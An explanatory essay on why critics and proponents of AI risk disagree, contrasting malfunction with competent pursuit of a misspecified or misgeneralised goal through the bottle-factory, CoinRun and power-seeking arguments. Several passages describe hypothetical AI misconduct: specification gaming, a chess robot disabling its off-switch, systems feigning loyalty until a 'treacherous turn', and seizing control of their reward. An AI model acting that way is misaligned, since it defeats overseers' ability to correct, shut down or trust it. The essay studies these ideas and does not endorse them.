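# Malfunction or the wrong goal: how critics and proponents of AI risk talk past each other

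## What it means for an AI to malfunction or to pursue the wrong goal

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could one day cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. Proponents of AI risk think a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues something other than what people intended, could do so. Critics reject that claim or heavily discount it. Much of the disagreement is about evidence and probability, but some of it arises because the two sides picture different events when they hear that an AI has "gone wrong".

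Suppose an engineer warns a factory owner that the new control system could ruin the business because of the target the owner has set for it. A colleague dismisses the warning because the system has passed every test, it has never crashed, and machines don't turn on their owners. All of that may be true, and the owner may still go bankrupt. The colleague has answered a worry about breakdown and revolt, which the engineer didn't raise.

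In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that popular accounts often begin with a machine that becomes conscious, turns against its creators and decides to destroy humanity. The mechanisms of harm they analyse require none of this, and they call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. They are careful not to conclude that a catastrophe will happen just because it wouldn't require hatred.

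### Where a system's objective comes from

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that determine how the program behaves. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, the behaviour comes from training instead. Developers choose an objective, which is a measure on which the system should score well, and a training process adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input) to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions in a real or simulated environment, and the objective is the total "reward" those actions earn.

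The objective is usually a stand-in for the intended goal, which is what the designers or users actually wanted, whether or not they stated it. The intended goal tends to have more conditions than anyone can put into a formula. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that moves a mug. Its designers want the mug in a new place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. Their formula might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. A robot could do very well on that formula and still crack the mug by setting it down too hard.

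### Three standards

To say that something malfunctions is always to compare it with a standard. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) give the example of a cheap dart gun that often misses, which is not defective so long as it hits about as often as other cheap dart guns. On their account, an artefact's specification and design supply the standard. For a trained AI system, there are at least three possible standards.

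A machine fails the program standard if it departs from its program or design, as when a chip burns out or a coding error makes the software depart from its design. A trained system fails the objective standard if it does poorly on the measure its developers trained it on. A chess program that loses most of its games fails this standard even if its code runs perfectly. An objective fails the goal standard if it doesn't match the intended goal, so this standard judges a choice that people made.

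Strictly speaking, a system malfunctions when it fails to do what its own design, program or training objective calls for. The term therefore covers failures to meet the program standard or the objective standard, but not the goal standard. A system can meet the first two and fail the third, and inspecting the machine will then reveal no fault.

Rudner and Toner come closest to this scheme. They separate the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the objective they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). A system fails the goal standard when the design specification differs from the ideal one, and the objective standard when the revealed specification differs from the design one. Rudner and Toner set aside ordinary breakdowns, though they point out that a system with a well-specified objective can still do harm if something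 unrelated fails or if its designer is malicious or doesn't care. A malicious designer's system might pass all three standards, but that problem is misuse, which is separate from the problems discussed below.

### The bottle factory

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the classic illustration in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A bottle factory runs on a program that aims at maximum productivity, and a huge stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's wider argument was about whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He gave no figures for the factory, so the ones below are invented.

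Suppose the factory can sell 6,000 bottles a day, and the owner sets the control system to maximise output. The plant makes 10,000 a day, so 4,000 go into the warehouse every evening. After 180 days, the warehouse holds 4,000 × 180 = 720,000 unsold bottles. Now suppose the owner instead has either a better plant, which makes 12,000 a day, or a worse one, which should make 10,000 but makes only 5,000 because of a fault.

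| Plant | Bottles made per day | Unsold after 180 days | Program standard | Objective standard | Goal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | 10,000 | 720,000 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Better engineered | 12,000 | 1,080,000 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Faulty | 5,000 | 0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The better plant makes 20% more bottles but leaves 50% more of them unsold, because sales don't rise with production. The faulty plant fails on all three counts, yet its warehouse is empty. Its owner misses 1,000 sales a day, but repairing the plant so that it made 10,000 bottles a day would cause unsold bottles to start piling up.

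Malfunctions can also do harm, as when a factory boiler bursts. The arithmetic shows only that reliability gives no protection against a bad objective and, past a certain point, adds to the damage.

### Failures that look alike from outside

A second owner might give the control system a sensible objective, matching output to sales. The system forecasts sales badly and makes 4,000 too many bottles a day, so after 180 days this owner too has 720,000 unsold bottles. This is a capability failure, meaning the system has the right goal but lacks the skill or reliability to achieve it. The two warehouses look identical, but improving the system has opposite effects in each case. Better forecasting shrinks this owner's pile, while better machinery enlarges the pile in Wiener's factory.

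Wiener's factory has a misspecified objective, one that differs from the intended goal so that scoring well can bring bad results. This often leads to reward hacking, or "specification gaming" as many researchers prefer to call it, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the objective. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who copies the right answers to a homework assignment and learns nothing. Rudner and Toner collect several cases from research. In a boat-racing video game, a system earned the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race. A program for playing tic-tac-toe evolved a way to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software, so the malfunction was in the opponent and not in the winner.

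Misspecified objectives also occur in more mundane settings. Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had previously hired. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the tool's objective was in effect to find applicants who resembled past hires. After some months, Amazon's engineers found that the tool was marking down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

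Goal misgeneralisation is harder to classify. The objective is sound, but the system learns a different goal that looked the same in training, then pursues it capably in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained system generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The score had not distinguished "go right" from "get the coin" in training, because going right had always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the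 training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both this failure and a capability failure in the same agent (a system that acts in an environment). The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shared the environment with an expert bot that did this correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that always took the wrong order, the agent followed that bot smoothly around every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe each one. Competently following the wrong bot scored well below zero, whereas getting stuck or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

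Researchers have tried to make the distinction exact. Langosco and colleagues say a system is pursuing the wrong goal if, in new conditions, it earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour looks more like that of something pursuing a goal than like the output of a fixed mechanism. They write the second condition as p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), holding on average, where τ is the path the system takes. The left side is the probability of that path if the system is optimising some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. The right side is its probability if the system is a "device" following a set routine. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions; otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability. They consider a system capable if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Neither definition mentions an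 inner wish, and Shah and colleagues state that theirs doesn't require the system to "desire" its goal, or even to represent a goal internally.

The CoinRun system, an example of goal misgeneralisation, passes the program standard, and its objective passes the goal standard because the points really were for the coin. The system passes the objective standard in training but fails it when the coin moves, so strictly speaking it malfunctions. Yet it does not behave like a machine that has broken down, and Shah and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that "break" or act randomly from goal misgeneralisation. Calling a failure a "malfunction" leaves out whether the system is still competent, which is often what matters most for judging danger. According to Langosco and colleagues, a system that fails for lack of capability risks accidents of incompetence, while one that capably pursues a wrong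 goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

Rebellion and malice differ from both malfunction and pursuing the wrong goal. A rebellious machine understands what its makers want and refuses it of its own will, while a malicious one wants to hurt them. A film robot that throws off its program would fail the program standard, but none of the three standards measures motive. They compare behaviour with a program, an objective or a goal. The bottle factory, for example, has no more ill will on the day of the bankruptcy than on the day it opened. The word "rogue" blurs the distinction, because people use it for any AI that acts outside what anyone authorised, whether or not they mean to suggest malice.

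Instrumental goals are often confused with rebellion. These are goals, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, that a system pursues because they help it achieve many other goals. A system that resisted being switched off for this reason might look rebellious, but its objective would explain the resistance without any resentment. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a system develops such goals depends on how people build it and on the constraints around it.

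### Two parallels: faulty software and car safety

Other fields draw similar distinctions. Floridi and colleagues, for example, divide malfunction into two kinds. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect from things of its type. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has some bad effect that a comparable artefact would avoid. One of their examples is a kitchen range that cooked food perfectly but scorched the floor underneath. No part had failed, but the makers had left out an adequate heat shield. On their view, a petrol car that pollutes is working properly as long as drivers have no comparable clean alternative. Once they do, the same exhaust could count as a misfunction, even though the car hasn't changed.

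They also argue that software, considered as a design that many computers can run, cannot dysfunction. If every copy gives the wrong result, the designers wrote a program for a function other than the one they meant, and the program carries out that mistaken design correctly. Wiener's factory fits this account well, because the error was made by whoever chose the target.

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) object that this argument credits software engineers with complete control over what a machine does and treats software as a self-contained unit. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and running it involves many people besides those who wrote it. Its performance can therefore worsen without a hardware failure or a design error. Their objection seems stronger still for trained systems, whose behaviour no engineer wrote. A developer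 who always put the coin on the right by accident, as the CoinRun researchers did on purpose, would still have written a correct objective and correct code, although one could call the coin's placement a design error.

The car industry has separate safety standards for the two kinds of failure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 26262 for hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without such faults. The introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explains the split. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle depart from it. But a car with no faults can still misread its surroundings, or its decision-making algorithm can do something its driver never expected. The introduction says these problems are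 particularly relevant to machine learning.

The match with the three standards isn't perfect. ISO 21448 covers both poor specifications of what the vehicle should do and poor performance in doing it. A camera system that can't make out a pedestrian in fog is therefore in the same category as a badly chosen rule for when to brake, although the first is a capability failure and the second is closer to a misspecified objective. ISO also concedes that one could interpret all of these shortcomings as "systematic faults", which would make them malfunctions. It keeps them separate because they require different measures. Engineers may have to change the specification, test the car in situations likely to cause trouble, and keep monitoring it once it is on the road.

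## The concern: a system that works well toward the wrong objective

Wiener's bottle factory bankrupted its owner and did little harm to anyone else. Proponents of AI risk think the same kind of mistake could be catastrophic with a far more capable system. They argue that people can't write down everything they care about, so the objectives they give to machines are incomplete. A system that optimises hard will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Resources and continued operation help with almost any objective, so a capable system has reason to secure both, even against the people in charge of it. They conclude that a system could do great harm without malice or malfunction.

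### What the objective leaves out

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell put the first two steps into one sentence. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values, and the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives more of his statement, including that his primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well a decision serves whatever goal the system has.

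For example, someone might have 100 units of a resource to divide between two uses, x and y. The true value of a division is √x + √y, so each extra unit given to one use adds less value than the one before. The system's objective is only √x, because whoever wrote it forgot about y.

| x | y | Objective (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 6 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
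| 64 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As x goes from 36 to 50, both scores rise, so the owner has good reason to be pleased. Past 50, the objective keeps rising but the true value falls. Between x = 64 and x = 100, the objective rises from 8 to 10 while the true value falls from 14 to 10. The last unit does the most damage, adding 0.05 to the objective and subtracting 0.95 from the true value. A weaker optimiser that got stuck at 64 would have served its owner better. The system that reaches 100 takes y's units without any hostility to y, because moving them to x raises the objective.

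In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. They illustrate it with a story they admit is apocryphal, about a factory that was given a quota for the number of nails it produced and made masses of tiny, useless ones. Changing the quota to weight fixed that, but the factory then made huge nails that were also useless.

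Russell later gave a more lurid example, which the philosopher Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to dispute its relevance. People ask a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. Its users asked for a fast cure but didn't mention the health of the people in the trials.

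In the calculation with x and y, the true value never drops below 10 because y can't fall below zero. That result is disappointing but hardly catastrophic. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the loss has no limit. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot's objective covers fewer than L of them.

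In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, put the freed resources into an attribute the objective includes, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. They remark that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be bad.

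The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility (the true value to them) below any given level u, however low. First, for every u, the set of achievable states worth at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that no attribute can go to infinity, up or down, while the person stays that well off. Gains in one attribute then can't make up for endless losses in another. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

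The theorem assumes that the robot optimises as far as it can and that nobody changes its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, at least in theory, a person who revises the objective at regular intervals can end up better off. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim needs a further qualification. Extreme side effects are likely when a system maximises or minimises a variable to the point where it takes unusual values. They are less obvious when the system only has to bring a variable to some plausible value, such as when it is told to order 6,000 bottles rather than as many as possible.

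### Why resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal

The third step of the argument explains why the system might get in people's way as well as neglect things. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk on that paper, uses the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so being off is a terrible outcome by its own measure, and it will act to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, although some adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face to object.

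To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot can expect to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off for good tonight. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 wins. If it disables the switch, it loses time in which it would have won 10 games, so it can expect 990. A system that picks the action with the higher expected number of wins disables the switch. The owner's wish to keep control has no weight in this calculation, just as y had none in the earlier one.

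Suppose the designers had thought of this and made the objective deduct 500 wins for tampering with the switch. Disabling the switch would then be worth 490 wins, so the robot would leave it alone. The robot has an incentive to resist in both versions, but that incentive affects what it does only if the objective leaves out the deduction or sets it too low. Much of the later dispute is about how likely that is.

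In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. This is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom allows that people might succeed in building a superintelligence that values human welfare, but he rejects the assumption that a clever enough machine must also be wise or kind.

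His instrumental convergence thesis says that many intelligent agents are likely to share certain instrumental goals, even if their final goals differ widely. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, improving their own reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent can have the first goal without valuing survival for its own sake, as long as it has another goal that its future self could help achieve.

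Modest goals don't necessarily avoid the problem. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by using the resources and has no better use for them, it keeps checking.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to become more intelligent itself. One that lacks advanced technology or faces equally strong rivals may find that acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile. His most alarming conclusions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he says competition could change those conclusions in ways nobody yet fully understands.

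The concerned side's choice of words hasn't always helped its case. Omohundro told his audience that the chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He meant that it would take what it needed without caring whom it hurt, but a listener could understandably picture a vicious machine. Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that people have instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

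### Carlsmith's power-seeking argument

Omohundro and Bostrom described incentives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out what else has to be true for those incentives to end in catastrophe. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having more power would do for those plans.
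2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will in fact seek power in this way and do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
5. The problem will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
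6. That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Because each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole argument. Carlsmith put the first at 65% and the whole at about 5%, which implies roughly 8% for the other five combined. He called the 5% estimate subjective and highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Someone who accepts every incentive that Omohundro and Bostrom described can still think the third or fifth premise is false.

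Like Shah and colleagues, Carlsmith distinguishes this worry from capability failure. He says misaligned behaviour is unintended but typically competent. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, or to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

Carlsmith doesn't think all misalignment threatens humanity, either. Suppose designers want a system to supply electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People could suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to keep control of the grid, so engineers can correct it. Similarly, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist cleanup. A system that seeks power would resist correction, and with enough skill it might succeed. Carlsmith thinks this resistance could turn an accident into a permanent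 loss of control.

By "power" Carlsmith means whatever helps many kinds of agent achieve many kinds of objective, and he suggests that "options-seeking" might have less misleading connotations. He notes that simple systems already learn to seek it. In a hide-and-seek game run by the AI company OpenAI, agents rewarded only for hiding or seeking learned to seize the blocks and ramps. He cautions that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did.

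### Deception without malice

Some on the concerned side expect AI systems to lie about their goals, wait for an opportunity and then take over. This sounds like a rebellion, and Bengio and colleagues call such systems "rogue", but they say explicitly that their scenarios don't depend on a fictional villain's malicious intent. They argue that the deception follows from the system's goals.

Suppose training has left a system with a goal that its operators didn't intend. If they found out, they would probably shut it down or retrain it, and then it couldn't achieve the goal. A system that understands this has reason to behave well while they are watching, until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom and others call the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". The system hides its goal for the same reason the chess robot disables its switch, though an observer would see feigned loyalty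 followed by a coup.

Bengio and colleagues add a second route, which starts from how developers train AI systems with rewards. They compare it to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get the fish, but once it grows into a grizzly, it can take the fish without doing what the trainer wants. An AI system's rewards are numbers in a computer's memory. A system that cared about reward and understood its training might conclude that the surest way to a high score was to take control of that memory. It would then have reason to prevent anyone from taking back control. The argument assumes a lot, since it requires the system to care about the reward itself, plan far ahead and have the means to carry out its plan.

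Bengio and colleagues hold that catastrophe doesn't require malice, but they also think AI systems could act maliciously. Developers train language models to continue text that people wrote, and people are sometimes malicious, so Bengio and colleagues expect these systems to absorb malicious human behaviour along with everything else. They also say that the likelihood of a catastrophe is very hard to determine, and they base their case for caution on how severe it would be.

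### Where "it works as optimised" stops fitting

When the objective is misspecified, it is accurate to say that the dangerous system works exactly as optimised. The system that drove x to 100 fulfilled its objective perfectly.

A system can look broken even when it is working well toward the wrong objective. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that mistakenly gives a little credit for an intermediate step as well as for the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but commits the system to 99 further turns that earn nothing, an average of 1 point per turn. Waiting at the intermediate step earns 5 points per turn, so the best-scoring system never moves, and anyone watching would conclude that it had jammed.

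Goal misgeneralisation only partly fits the phrase "a system that works well toward the wrong objective". The CoinRun system learned to run skilfully, but its training objective was to reach the coin, which it generally ran past once the researchers moved it. Bengio and colleagues treat misspecification and misgeneralisation as two separate ways for a system to end up with the wrong goal, and argue that either is enough to create the danger.

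The distinction matters because some prominent warnings rely mainly on the second route. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems rather than designing them, and that the resulting goals won't be the ones the companies trained for. Proposing a better objective doesn't answer this argument, because they expect the system to end up with a different goal anyway.

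Reward tampering is even harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues class it as a kind of misgeneralisation, because people wanted the system to learn the task and it learned to control the reward. But they also argue that this would be the correct thing for a reward-maximising system to learn. Carlsmith's description, unintended but competent, covers all these cases without implying that anyone got what they optimised for.

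### Doubts about whether AI systems will have such goals

All of this assumes that advanced AI systems will pursue goals fairly relentlessly. Grace (2022) doubts that assumption in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). She presents her objections as gaps in the argument that someone may be able to fill, and accepts that a perfect maximiser would often have an interest in controlling everything.

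Grace's main complaint is that "goal-directed" covers very different things. A thermostat pushes a room toward 20 degrees. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A true maximiser of room temperature would upgrade the house, fund research into heating and build a mining empire to pay for it. Grace thinks many useful systems could fall well short of that extreme, and she calls them "weak pseudo-agents". Such a system might tidy a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would do this reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do it.

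She also doubts that the market favours maximisers. If they tend to produce nasty surprises, customers will want something tamer, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

Omohundro gave a reason to expect systems to become more like maximisers over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste money travelling in circles. A system that can modify itself has reason to remove such inconsistencies, and in the limit it would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent. Grace replies that a muddled system may do a muddled job of repairing itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its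 preferences will still be circular. Bostrom had already conceded something similar, that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, try to do without maximisers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some outcome, however it does so. The risk then depends on how hard the outcome is to achieve. A system can drive a car across town by following rules, but one that reliably achieves something nobody on Earth currently knows how to achieve must find new ways of doing so. They expect many of those ways to involve gathering resources or manipulating people. They also expect competition to push people toward harder tasks. For example, an election is harder to win when the opponent has an equally powerful AI system.

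This reply makes the argument depend less on an idealised picture of rationality. But a new way to cure a disease need not involve taking power from anyone, and Jenner and Treutlein acknowledge that their view of how dangerous the hardest tasks would be rests more on intuition than on precise argument.

Grace also questions how wrong a goal must be to cause disaster. People live with differences in values, usually without disaster, so an AI system's values might also differ slightly from ours without causing one. The calculation with x and y supports her. If the objective gives y only 90% of its proper weight, the system chooses x ≈ 55 and y ≈ 45, for a true value of 14.12, when the best possible is 14.14. Even at half the proper weight, the true value is 13.42. The serious damage came from leaving y out entirely. Grace compares this to drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose,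 a mistake that image generators rarely make because they learn from many examples.

Jenner and Treutlein accept that some small errors are harmless. If an objective never differs from the true value by more than some amount ε, the state that scores best on it falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε. But they worry about objectives that are nearly perfect in situations people understand well and badly wrong in others. Grace's comparison is also weak because an image generator produces typical faces, while a system instructed to find the most face-like image possible might produce something no human would recognise as a face.

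Thorstad objects to the step from incentives to behaviour. He separates three claims that people discussing instrumental convergence tend to treat as one: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system that valued human tea-drinking slightly too highly would be misaligned by most definitions, but that would give it no reason to overthrow anyone.

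Applied to the chess robot, Thorstad's question is why anyone should expect the deduction for disabling the switch to be too small. He grants that training can go wrong, but says that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to the degree his third claim needs, and that many examples involve very simple systems. He also thinks that modern language models understand their instructions too well to act as Russell's cancer-curing machine does. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, argue that if a system's main goal conflicts with an imperfect safety rule, greater ability makes the system better at finding the rule's loopholes, so a small error in the rule matters more as the system improves.

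## The objection that machines do not rebel

Many critics begin by asking why a machine would want power at all. LeCun and Zador (2019), in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, answer that it wouldn't. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Zador is a neuroscientist. They think people overestimate the danger of a takeover because humans descend from often violent primates, whose intelligence helped them dominate one another. People therefore tend to assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate.

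LeCun and Zador compare intelligence to horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule. They point out that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are intelligent, so something else must explain the fighting, and LeCun and Zador suggest testosterone. One intelligent animal that doesn't seek dominance is enough to support their argument, though a few species can't show what usually happens.

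The psychologist Pinker makes the point more generally in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), where he argues that fear of superintelligent machines confuses intelligence with motivation. He is responding to the argument that because people used their moderate intelligence to domesticate or exterminate less intelligent animals, a far more intelligent machine would do the same to people. Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes human goals such as dominating rivals to the competition of natural selection, and sees no law that would give every intelligent system the same goals.

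Critics still raise this objection. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, blames the fear of an AI uprising on our habit of attributing human emotions and drives to machines. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), answers "nothing much". He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that a superintelligent AI would just sit there waiting for input. His description fits a chatbot better than an agent that someone has already given a long task.

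### The argument in steps

With some further steps about faults, the objection becomes an argument against takeover in general:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. The urge to dominate others is a product of natural selection.
3. A machine might have that urge if it evolved under similar competition, or if someone copied it from a creature that did.
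4. A designed machine has neither history. It has only the goals its makers give it.
5. So unless its makers want it to be hostile, only a fault could make it hostile.
6. A faulty machine is a poor conqueror, because a takeover would require a great many things to go right.
7. A designed machine is therefore very unlikely to take over unless someone wants it to.

LeCun, Zador and Pinker argue mainly for the objection's claims about intelligence, evolution and design. Its claims about faults go beyond what they wrote, though LeCun and Zador list failures in life-critical applications as a real risk, separate from takeover.

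A fault would usually hinder a takeover. For example, if a takeover needed 50 steps and failing at any one of them ruined it, a system that got each step right 99% of the time would have about a 61% chance of completing all 50. If a fault lowered its reliability to 90% per step, the chance would drop to about 0.5%.

A fault doesn't have to make a system less capable. If a programmer types a minus sign where the design calls for a plus, the system may pursue the opposite of what its makers intended, which could be a terrible goal, and still get each step right 99% of the time. This is a malfunction because the code departs from its design. So it is reasonable to say that faulty machines would generally be bad at taking over, but there are some worrying exceptions.

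### Evolved, copied and designed machines

Boudry says in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, an essay for the website Human Progress, that whether to be terrified of a superhuman computer depends on whether it evolved through natural selection. He would be afraid of superintelligent aliens, because they probably would have evolved that way. His objection therefore allows that some superintelligent beings would be extremely dangerous.

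A computer simulation of a particular person's brain would presumably keep that person's ambition, fear of death and kindness, even though the simulation itself didn't evolve. A chess program is at the other extreme, since nothing in the way it was made gave it feelings about its rivals.

Language models are harder to classify because developers design the training, but the models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) compares this text to a genome because it carries human values and behaviour into the model. Estep thinks that when a language model appears to protect itself, it is more likely to be imitating people than to have worked out that survival would be useful. Estep also thinks the text explains why models already share many human values.

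This weakens the claim that a designed machine has only the goals its makers give it. Boudry notes that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding, because domestication never fully erased their wild ancestors' instincts. A language model has no wild ancestors, but it learns from a record of what people do when they are afraid, jealous or ambitious, and developers have to train some of that behaviour out. A model that imitates a person who refuses to be replaced could do damage even if it feels no fear.

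### Whether competition could breed selfish AI

Another challenge is that designed systems may evolve after all. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: systems vary, some variants do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness, so he expected competing companies and armies to end up with selfish, power-seeking AI.

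Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. They accept that one can call this natural selection, but they say Hendrycks's conclusion holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Humans still make that choice for AI. They point out that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild.

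How well this works depends on how well the breeders spot trouble. Suppose 1% of the copies of an AI system are a variant that takes more computing power than anyone authorised. This variant gets more work done, so customers order more of it, and the ratio of its copies to ordinary ones grows by 10% each round. If nobody intervenes, it makes up 99% of all copies after 100 rounds.

If developers test every new copy and scrap 20% of the grasping ones, the variant's growth relative to the ordinary kind is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 per round, and it dies out. If the tests catch only 5%, its relative growth is 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, and after 100 rounds it makes up about 45% of copies. The break-even point is roughly 9%, so fairly poor tests can be enough, as long as they cancel out the bad trait's commercial advantage.

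Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, doubt that tests will be good enough. *Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they say, even very simple systems reliably evolve cheating and deception. After Boudry published a commentary on the paper, they added in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked from outward behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes.

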